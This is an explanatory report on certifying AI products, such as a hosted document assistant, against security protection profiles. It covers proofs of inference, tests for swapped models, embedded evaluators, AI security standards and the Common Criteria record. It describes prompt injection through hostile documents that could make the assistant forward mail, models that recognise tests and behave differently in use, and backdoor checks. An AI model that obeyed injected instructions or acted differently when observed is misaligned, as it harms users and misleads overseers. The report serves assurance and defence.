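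According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, and that the proof does not hide the model's architecture. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove ordinary floating-point serving with random sampling, but reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

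Some schemes need less computation because they check only a random part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to every intermediate value and then reveals one path through the network, which the client can check in about 12 milliseconds. However, the client has to see the weights along that path, and a single check would usually miss the change if the server altered only a few values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves a sample of layers, and has been run on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only once.

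### Testing an interface for a swapped model

Customers who receive neither attestations nor proofs can still look for signs that a provider has replaced the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or fine-tuned version, or a different model altogether.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test for whether an interface is serving a given model. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the interface and from a reference copy of the model, then measures how far the two sets differ. To allow for chance, testers commonly shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and measure the difference after each shuffle. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the interface is not serving the reference model as configured.

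*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, replies from one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed from those of the official models. Matching replies would have been less conclusive, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sent.

The test's error rates can be high in both directions. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), it flagged a different underlying model only 78% of the time. It also flagged the right model 8% of the time after a small change in randomness, and 61% of the time after a change in how much the model reasoned before answering. Those flags would be false alarms for a customer who cares only about the model's identity, but useful for a certified assistant, because the certificate also covers those settings.

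A vendor can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests diverted, using fingerprints that its testers built for 16 models from trusted interfaces. The tester needs more replies when the vendor diverts fewer requests.

A private model has no public reference copy, but the laboratory could save several thousand replies during the evaluation and compare later replies with them. The laboratory would have to keep the prompts secret, since a vendor that recognised them could route them to the certified version. Even then, the test would probably miss a small rise in the failure rate on hostile documents.

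### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can also let an evaluator work with the model through the developer's staff and systems. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends analysis code, and the developer runs it on the weights and returns only the result. ZkAudit adds a proof to this exchange. Without a proof or an attestation, the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the code unaltered on the right file. Evaluators on site can check more of this, for example by starting the run and comparing the file's hash with the release records.

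In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October both companies were still seeking terms that would give them strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

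Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work apart from METR's other staff, and that Anthropic may share architectural details after internal approval.

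Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. It also notes that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

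OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see some internal resources, including saved versions of models, source code and training data. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

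Evaluators on site also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

People inside a company can discover things that no proof covers, such as a failed test that the developer left out of its records. But a customer has to trust their report and can't use it to check which model is answering today. The two approaches also protect different secrets. FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which Anthropic doesn't normally show even to METR. A developer that also wants to keep its architecture secret might refuse to use the current proof systems for its private models.

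### Tying the document assistant's result to the deployed version

For the document assistant, the steps must follow a fixed order. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its release list, which covers the weights and everything else inside the boundary. The laboratory then sends its hostile documents, in encrypted form, to a trusted execution environment that holds the complete assistant and a realistic test mailbox. After 10,600 trials, the environment releases the number of failures, signed together with the hashes of the release list, the test code and the documents. The certification body prints the hash of the release list on the certificate.

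When a customer starts using the service, the company's mail server requests an attestation before it grants access to any mailbox. It compares the attested hash with the one on the certificate and refuses access if they differ. The employee's documents are encrypted to a key that only the attested software holds, so the vendor can't secretly pass them to another model on the way. Any change to the release list produces a new hash, and the mail server then blocks the assistant until the certification body has dealt with the update.

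The profile requires the vendor's assistant to present a current attestation for every session. The mail server is outside the boundary, so its check becomes an objective for the environment. The profile also has to assume that the chip's signing key is safe. A customer can't verify this, so the assumption fails one of the four conditions for acceptability. If the key isn't safe, the approval step may not help either, because a vendor that can forge attestations can also replace the software that enforces approval.

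A vendor whose model doesn't fit on the protected hardware could offer random challenges instead. Each company would pick a few dozen past requests a month and demand zero-knowledge proofs for them, which the vendor could produce overnight. This fits *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which favours zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand and trusted hardware where the parties accept it. But a company would learn that the vendor had swapped models only after the substitute had processed its mail. Today's proofs also cover only the language model, so the filters and permission checks would still need an attestation or an inspection.

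## Other specifications for AI security and safety

A company buying a document assistant is unlikely to find one certified against an AI protection profile, but it can ask the vendor to follow another published specification. A protection profile lists threats, sets objectives, specifies the evidence used to decide whether a product passes, and can let the developer keep the weights. Each alternative does some of these things.

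Several of these specifications are lists of controls, meaning security measures for organisations that develop or run AI systems. NIST is writing two, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* and the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), usually known as the Cyber AI Profile. The European standards body ETSI has finished EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

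China's national standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), covers chatbots and similar public services. The other documents concern a single developer or model: the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

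| Specification | Does it name the threats? | Does it set objectives? | Does it fix the evidence? | Can an outsider check without the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays | Yes, by their entries in NIST's list of attacks | Only through the controls | No pass marks | Mostly, from settings and records |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Not as its starting point | Yes, as outcomes for an organisation | No | Yes, but this shows little about the model |
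| EN 304 223 | Gives examples; each developer analyses its own | Yes, as 13 broad principles | No pass marks | Mostly, from documents and tests |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes, in five groups, plus generative AI | Yes, for each group | Types of test, but the provider chooses what is relevant | For some tests |
| GB/T 45654 | Names 31 kinds of bad content, not attackers | Yes | Yes, with question banks, sample sizes and pass rates | Yes, given unfiltered outputs and training data |
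| Code of Practice | Names four main risks | The developer decides what risk is acceptable | Fixes the process more than the tests | Partly, with the access the developer provides |
| Company safety frameworks | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | Only as far as the developer allows |
| Safety-case templates | Only those in the argument | Yes, as claims | Leave blanks for it | Depends on the evidence |

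### Control lists from NIST and the European standards bodies

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from it for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January, describes how NIST makes this selection. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls, marks the controls that an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to a use case. Each entry identifies the attack it addresses, much as a protection profile traces a requirement to a threat.

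Under the entry on least privilege, "the organization identifies and authorizes the minimum set of access rights" for people, services, models and data pipelines. For the document assistant, this control would keep the model out of other employees' mailboxes, and an assessor could check this from the permission settings. It would not limit how often the model follows instructions in a hostile document. Each organisation that uses an overlay also decides which controls it needs, so two companies could follow the same overlay and protect their assistants differently.

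NIST planned to publish the first drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, its project page still listed the January outline as the newest text. That outline covers predictive AI, such as forecasting when a machine needs maintenance. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which would matter most for the document assistant, come later in the series. NIST also renamed the project in October because an executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An overlay for "super intelligence" systems may therefore still cover predictive AI.

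NIST's Cyber AI Profile is a "community profile", which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to goals that a group of organisations share. NIST has written others for manufacturing and finance. Despite the similar name, a community profile is not a protection profile. The Cyber AI Profile's guidelines are organised by the outcomes an organisation should achieve, so it contains no requirements that a laboratory could test a product against. The only version so far is a preliminary draft from December 2025. According to NTIA's *NIST NCCoE Cyber AI Profile Virtual Working Session Series*, the next draft will cover in more detail AI agents and "zero trust", an approach to security that verifies every request for access.

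Of the four control lists, only EN 304 223 is complete. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards. It groups its 13 principles by stage, from design to the disposal of old models and data. One provision requires developers and operators to build AI systems that can withstand attacks, unusual inputs and breakdowns. It does not specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand or how often it may fail, so one assessor could pass an assistant that another would fail.

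Other provisions in EN 304 223 are easier to check:

- An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires.
- Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others.
- Operators must tell users before they update a model.
- If human oversight is one of the safeguards, the developer or operator must build and verify technical measures to support it.

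Under the last of these, a vendor would have to build something like the approval step for new recipients and verify that it works, rather than just assume that operators review every action. But independent security testing is only a recommendation.

ETSI gives examples of how to apply the standard in a separate guide, TR 104 128, and guidance on assessing conformity in TS 104 216. Much of what an evaluator needs is therefore outside the standard itself. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026), ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a framework for assessing AI systems repeatedly as they change. A protection profile for a hosted assistant could use such a method.

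The draft prEN 18282 comes closest of the four to a protection profile. Providers identify the system's assets, vulnerabilities and threats, work out which risks matter, choose measures and test them. The draft covers five groups of problems: poisoned data, poisoned models, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each group, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Its chapter on testing covers acceptance criteria and what the attacker is assumed to know. A compulsory annex lists AI-specific assets. The French laboratory CLR Labs already takes the assets for its proposed protection profile from this draft.

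The draft is more flexible than a profile that requires exact conformance, and its approach resembles demonstrable conformance. CEN-CENELEC states that if a technique is not reasonably attainable, "the provider can apply alternative measures", as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation.

The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a separate assessment would probably have to cover much of the document assistant's mail connector and its permission checks. It also defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, so it doesn't cover a model that sends an unrequested email when no attacker is involved. The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

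### China's requirements for generative AI services

GB/T 45654 is the closest existing document to a profile with fixed tests for a class of AI products. Its forerunner was TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. According to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, TC260-003 already covered training data, the model and safety measures, and included instructions for providers to assess them. The committee turned it into a national standard, which China issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November.

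The class consists of services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public. The standard is mainly aimed at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process of registering them. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

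An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence or pornography.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information.

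These are unwanted results, with neither the threat agent nor the asset that a Common Criteria threat needs. They would fit better into a protection profile as an organisational security policy. The testing method could help even profile writers who choose very different risks.

To test what the model generates, the assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious or other beliefs, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss these subjects. All three banks need updating at least once a month. The tests can therefore change while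 the standard stays the same, as with the toolboxes for fake fingerprints.

**Samples and pass rates.** The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the first bank for people to grade the model's answers, and at least 1,000 for grading by automated tools such as keyword lists and classifiers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable under each method. To test refusals, the assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Both limits are needed, as with fingerprint readers, because either would be easy to meet alone.

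The Standardization Administration of China puts the 90% limit in the main text, and the sample sizes and the two refusal limits in an appendix for reference. The main text is stricter about refusals than the appendix because it requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, with no allowance for errors.

People also test the training data. For each type, such as text or images, they check at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

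The pass rates apply to the sample results and make no allowance for chance. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate of a service that only just passes. The last column shows the most failures an assessor could allow and still claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is within the limit.

| Test | Sample | Failures allowed | Upper bound on the true failure rate | Failures allowed if the bound had to meet the limit |
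|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 11.7% | 84 |
| Refusing what it should refuse | 300 | 15 (5%) | 7.6% | 8 |
| Answering what it should answer | 300 | 15 (5%) | 7.6% | 8 |
| Acceptable training data, checked by people | 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 4.5% | 139 |

A model whose true failure rate is 11% would pass the first test about one time in six. These calculations treat the questions as independent draws from a much larger supply. If the assessor cares only about the 2,000 questions in the bank, the first bound falls to about 11.2%, because the sample covers half of them.

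A bigger problem is that the score is averaged across all risks. If the bank contains the minimum of 50 questions on a risk, a random half of the bank will include about 25 of them. A model could therefore fail every question on four such risks, or on ten of the risks with only 20 questions each, and still score 90%. For example, a chatbot could pass even if it revealed personal information whenever someone asked for it.

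Separate pass marks for each risk would prevent this, but they would need larger samples. Even if a model answered all ten sampled questions on one risk correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for that risk would be 26%.

The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. It does not require new questions for the second test, so a developer could train the model to handle the questions in the bank and pass without making it much safer on others. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this risk only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

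An outside assessor can run all of the tests without a copy of the weights, but needs more than an ordinary account. The 90% limit applies to the model's raw output, so the assessor must see the answers before the service's filters remove anything. The assessor also needs samples of the training data, which a developer may be as reluctant to share as the weights.

For other requirements, the assessor mostly reads documents. For example, developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, and the assessor checks that they have a method and have kept records of using it. The assessor can therefore confirm that the developer looked for backdoors, but not that the model has none.

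A company would learn little from GB/T 45654 about the document assistant's main weakness. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks, but the assessor only checks that they have a monitoring system, a way to detect such attacks, and logs. No test measures how often the model follows instructions in a document. The vendor could therefore meet every pass rate even if a document can make the assistant forward the employee's mail to a stranger. The standard also might not apply, since an assistant that a company offers only to its own staff is arguably not a service to the public.

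### Documents for one developer or one model

In a safety framework, an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an early example. These frameworks resemble a security target that claims no protection profile, because the developer describes the problem, chooses the requirements and decides what counts as enough. Readers can check whether a company kept its promises, if it publishes enough information, but they can't easily compare companies that made different promises.

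The EU's Code of Practice makes the frameworks more alike. Signatories must write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model they release. They must all consider four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also name the kinds of attacker, including insiders, from whom they protect the model's weights, which is close to the Common Criteria idea of a threat.

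In the model report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. Independent evaluators normally take part, but the developer can go without them for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

The Code sets out the steps of the assessment but leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could run similar tests of whether their models help with cyberattacks, get similar results and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. A protection profile would set the same limit for both, but setting it would be difficult for such risks because there is no agreed way to convert a test score into a probability of harm. The Code's approach is reasonable for a few developers with very different models, if the AI Office has the staff to examine each developer's argument.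 It would suit the document assistant less well, since many vendors will sell similar products and most buyers can't assess a long argument for each.

### Whether a safety-case template can replace a profile

A safety case starts with a claim about a system and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A template provides the structure of the argument so that developers can reuse it. For the document assistant, the main claim might be that it rarely leaks the contents of a mailbox. This could rest on three smaller claims:

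1. The mail connector stops email to new recipients until the employee approves it.
2. In the laboratory's tests, the model rarely obeys instructions to write to a regular contact.
3. The model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

The written rationale in a protection profile doesn't have to justify the third claim, that test results hold outside the laboratory. Hardly anyone would question this claim for a firewall, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. A safety case states the claim as part of its argument, so a reviewer can see that the evidence for it is weak.

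A template alone cannot replace a protection profile, however, because each developer fills in the details. One vendor could support the second claim with 500 clumsy attacks, while another uses 10,600 trials and a team of experts. Both safety cases would have the same structure, but a buyer couldn't treat them as equivalent. A template that also fixed the failure limit, the strength of the attacker, the minimum evidence and the evaluators' checks would effectively be a protection profile.

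An older German scheme has the same limitation. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) guide developers and assessors from a risk analysis through objectives and criteria to measures and an overall verdict for six topics, including fairness, reliability and data protection. They argue that quality criteria depend heavily on how people use the system, so software that screens job applicants needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies. This is a good reason not to set one limit for all AI, but a weaker objection to setting one for a narrow class such as document assistants, whose uses are much more alike.

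Profile writers could combine the two approaches by publishing a short safety case with the profile, explaining why passing the tests supports the claim on the certificate. A vendor would then have to add its own argument only where its product differed.

### Who could make a profile binding

A protection profile has no legal force by itself. In the EU, a technical specification usually gains legal effect through a harmonised standard, which CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Developers may choose another way to comply, but they then have to prove that it meets the legal requirements.

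CEN-CENELEC's draft is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements but does not yet have harmonised status. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, lists no EU directive or regulation for that standard. Until the harmonised standards are available, companies have only provisional guidance, such as a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

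The AI Act also gives Common Criteria certificates a more direct route to legal weight. Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The EU must first publish the scheme's reference in the Official Journal. One EU scheme already uses Common Criteria, so a certificate based on an AI profile could qualify without the profile first becoming a European standard. This would not help with risks outside cybersecurity, or give the vendor of an assistant that isn't high-risk any reason to apply.

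Profiles could also fill a gap in the AI Act's product assessments. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and Kuch criticise the Act for relying on procedures from other EU product laws, because the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately consider the risks specific to AI. They also question whether various procedures are suitable for AI systems at all. A profile could give assessors AI-specific tests to use within those procedures, but it couldn't change which products legally require an outside assessor.

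In the United States, a state could use a profile to specify what auditors check under an audit requirement like the one in Illinois SB 315. If a law has auditors check a developer only against its own safety framework, a company that promises less can pass more easily. Legislators or regulators could instead name a profile as the minimum standard for products in its class. California could also use its auditor registry to help ensure that auditors are competent, for example by listing only those who had found enough of the hidden behaviours planted in a set of test models.

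A government department, bank or hospital group can require conformity with a profile in its contracts without any new law, and can set a date after which it will accept only certified products. US federal agencies already use SP 800-53, so contracts may require the overlays sooner than an AI profile. A large customer may be able to insist on a certificate, but a small one will usually have to accept whatever evidence the vendor already has.

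## What certification against profiles has achieved for ordinary products

From July 2002, US federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence work. Anyone who proposes a similar requirement for AI is relying on the record of certification for ordinary products. Supporters of Common Criteria claim that certification lets buyers compare products, that certified products have fewer vulnerabilities, and that vendors and laboratories avoid repeating each other's work. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

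### Comparing products and saving work

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American certification scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the scheme. GAO interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials, and sent a survey to 24 agencies. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. Eleven said the products had helped them decide what to buy, nine valued the documentation, and only one mentioned greater standardisation.

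This modestly supports the claim about comparison. The survey collected opinions and didn't check whether the agencies had chosen better products. Profiles were also optional at the time, so two vendors of similar products could each write their own security target. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post that defends Common Criteria against a well-known critic, concedes that profiles probably hadn't caught on as the people behind the project expected. One reason it gives is that they take a lot of time and effort to write.

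Agencies also had trouble finding suitable products on the list. Ten of the 18 said it didn't have the most current versions, and seven said products they needed were missing. But the list grew quickly after the purchasing rule took effect, from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. This suggests that a large customer can bring vendors into a scheme.

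The claim about repeated work has the strongest support. In 2006, 22 countries belonged to the recognition arrangement and accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, so a vendor could have a product evaluated once and sell it in all of them. GAO doesn't estimate how much this saved. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that membership had reached 31 by March 2021, and it has since grown to 36. But recognition now stops at EAL2 unless the product conforms to a collaborative profile, so some vendors save less than they would have in 2006.

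The first evaluation is still expensive. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual price at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the time at months or even years. Laboratories told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to write the documents before any testing could begin. A vendor that kept its documents up to date could complete the next evaluation faster and at lower cost. Few small firms could make the "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment" that Microsoft (2002) described for Windows 2000.

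### Whether certified products have fewer vulnerabilities

NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found flaws in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes each on average. One laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had examined. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software.

However, vendors could respond to a flaw by removing the affected feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. NIAP also had no scheme-wide figures on findings and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors. GAO therefore concluded that nobody had measured whether the process was effective, and recommended that NIAP consider collecting these figures.

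Janovsky and colleagues downloaded the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and used software to match product names and versions to the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of them checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The team found at least one published vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7% of the total. That figure offers little reassurance, because the software found a database entry for only 684 of the products, and 53% of those had a vulnerability.

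About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of those products may already have contained a patch, but the public documents often don't list the patches in a certified version. The most common weaknesses, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking, were much the same as in open-source software.

The study also tested whether products that went through more demanding evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean the product with the stricter requirement always had the better record, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table shows some results for vulnerabilities published while the certificate was valid.

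| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Procedure for fixing flaws | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

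Products that underwent stricter evaluation had slightly fewer vulnerabilities at best, but those vulnerabilities were noticeably less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the link between stricter evaluation and lower severity strong, which overstates it, because a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings.

Factors other than the evaluation could also be the cause. Vendors tend to seek high levels for small, specialised products and lower ones for large, complicated products, and these two kinds of product would differ even without certificates. The number of published vulnerabilities depends on how many people look for them and whether the vendor reports them. This might explain the last row, since a firm with a good procedure for fixing flaws may publish more of them. The study had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't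 show that certification itself made products safer.

It also leaves out smartcards, which undergo the most demanding certification. Smartcard makers rarely use the public database, and the study found only two distinct vulnerabilities for these products.

### Windows 2000 and a profile that asked for too little

In October 2002, NIAP certified Windows 2000 at EAL4 with an additional requirement for fixing flaws. The certificate was based on the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency derived from one of the Orange Book's classes. The profile lists no threats and draws its objectives from three organisational policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may see only what they need, and they must be accountable for what they do on it.

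The profile is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protects against casual or accidental attempts to get around security. It explicitly excludes determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, advised ordinary buyers not to connect a system certified this way to the internet, use it for email, or install software from any developer they didn't completely trust. He compared the certificate to a high rating for software that reliably paints the screen red when the customer needs it black. He also acknowledged that the profile used was the most complete standard one for operating systems at the time, and that commercial Unix systems had nothing better.

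Shapiro's criticism of the assurance level is less convincing. He claimed that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't have to examine the software at all. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the evaluators ran Microsoft's complete automated test suite on five configurations and wrote more tests where they found gaps. EAL4 also required them to examine some of the source code. In a later email, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), Shapiro questioned whether the product could properly have received EAL4, since he understood EAL3 to be the profile's maximum. He warned that he might be mistaken, and he probably was, because a vendor can normally supply more evidence than a profile requires.

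The flaw was in the profile. The evaluators tested what it required, but it described a computer that few people owned. NIAP's report made the flaw harder to notice by warning that users might try to bypass the security controls, when the profile assumed that they would cooperate. A profile for document assistants would repeat the mistake if it assumed that senders were trustworthy.

An evaluation's scope can also be too narrow. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed the local network could always be trusted. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network connection, the part of the camera an intruder would be most likely to attack.

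### ROCA, EUCLEAK and tests that missed the flaw

The ROCA flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2017, affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. A software library on the chips generated weak RSA keys, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. Governments, including Estonia's, used the chips in identity cards.

The evaluators' analysis missed the flaw. The scope and the profile do not seem to have been the main problem, because the certificates for two of the chips named the faulty version of the library, which made it part of the certified product, and generating secure keys is a basic purpose of such a chip. The flaw was visible from outside the chip, because the public keys had unusual statistical properties, but only to someone who knew which pattern to look for.

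The certificates were more useful after the discovery, though only to people who knew how to search them. In June 2017, an Austrian provider sent EU governments a memo naming two affected products. By following the references between certificates, a reader could trace those products to two chips, and the chips to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's card isn't among them, because it used a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the flaw only in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the cards. Janovsky and colleagues later used software to search for the library itself. They linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

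AI products could have the same problem. Many vendors may build assistants on the same model, and customers who hear of a weakness in it will want to know which products use that model. Certificates should therefore list the model and its exact version in a form that software can search.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. The time taken by one step in making a digital signature varied slightly with secret numbers. Someone with physical access to a device, such as a YubiKey used for signing in to websites, could measure its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes, calculate the secret key and copy the device. The attack requires expensive equipment and considerable skill.

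NinjaLab counts about 80 evaluations at the highest levels that missed the flaw over 14 years. The tests were again at fault, since laboratories that evaluate security chips are supposed to look for this kind of leak, and they assume attackers with good equipment. The evaluations were almost certainly not all independent, because evaluators of a card that contains a certified chip generally rely on the chip's certificate for the parts they can't easily examine again. This reuse saves vendors a lot of work, but it also allows one mistake to spread to every product built on the chip.

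Roche found an older smartcard with a similar chip that let him run his own programs. He used it to work out how the library operated, and then attacked a YubiKey. AI evaluators can use open models in the same way. A profile could also require that, every few years, a laboratory that hasn't evaluated the shared model before search it for vulnerabilities.

### Opposite reforms in the United States and Britain

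The United States responded to the weaknesses of the old system by writing more detailed profiles. NIAP now requires exact conformance to a profile it has approved, and each profile comes with fixed test activities. A vendor can no longer choose a convenient set of claims and pair it with a high assurance level. NIAP wants tests that any competent laboratory can repeat with the same result, so that a certificate means the same thing for every product of a type.

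Fixed tests also leave less to the judgement of the laboratory, which the vendor pays. Janovsky and colleagues consider this payment a conflict of interest because it gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail.

After Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates, it developed what it calls principles-based assurance. The evaluator breaks broad principles about how a vendor designs, develops and maintains a product into specific claims, then gathers evidence for each claim and judges how much confidence it justifies. The buyer uses that judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Centre argues that a pass or fail against a checklist describes a product on one day, and that vendors learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming more secure. Detailed requirements also go out of date much sooner than a principle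 such as giving software no more access than it needs.

The failures above support parts of both arguments. Exact conformance makes certificates easier to compare, but it wouldn't have helped Windows 2000 if the approved profile had still assumed friendly users. Fixed tests would have caught ROCA only if someone had thought to include a check for that pattern in the keys. A British evaluator could have asked how the library chose its numbers, but another might not have, and buyers would have found the two reports hard to compare.

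The correlations reported by Janovsky and colleagues are inconclusive because American profiles usually require only the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis and specify much of the actual testing in their own test activities. A product that a laboratory tested in detail can therefore look lightly examined in that data.

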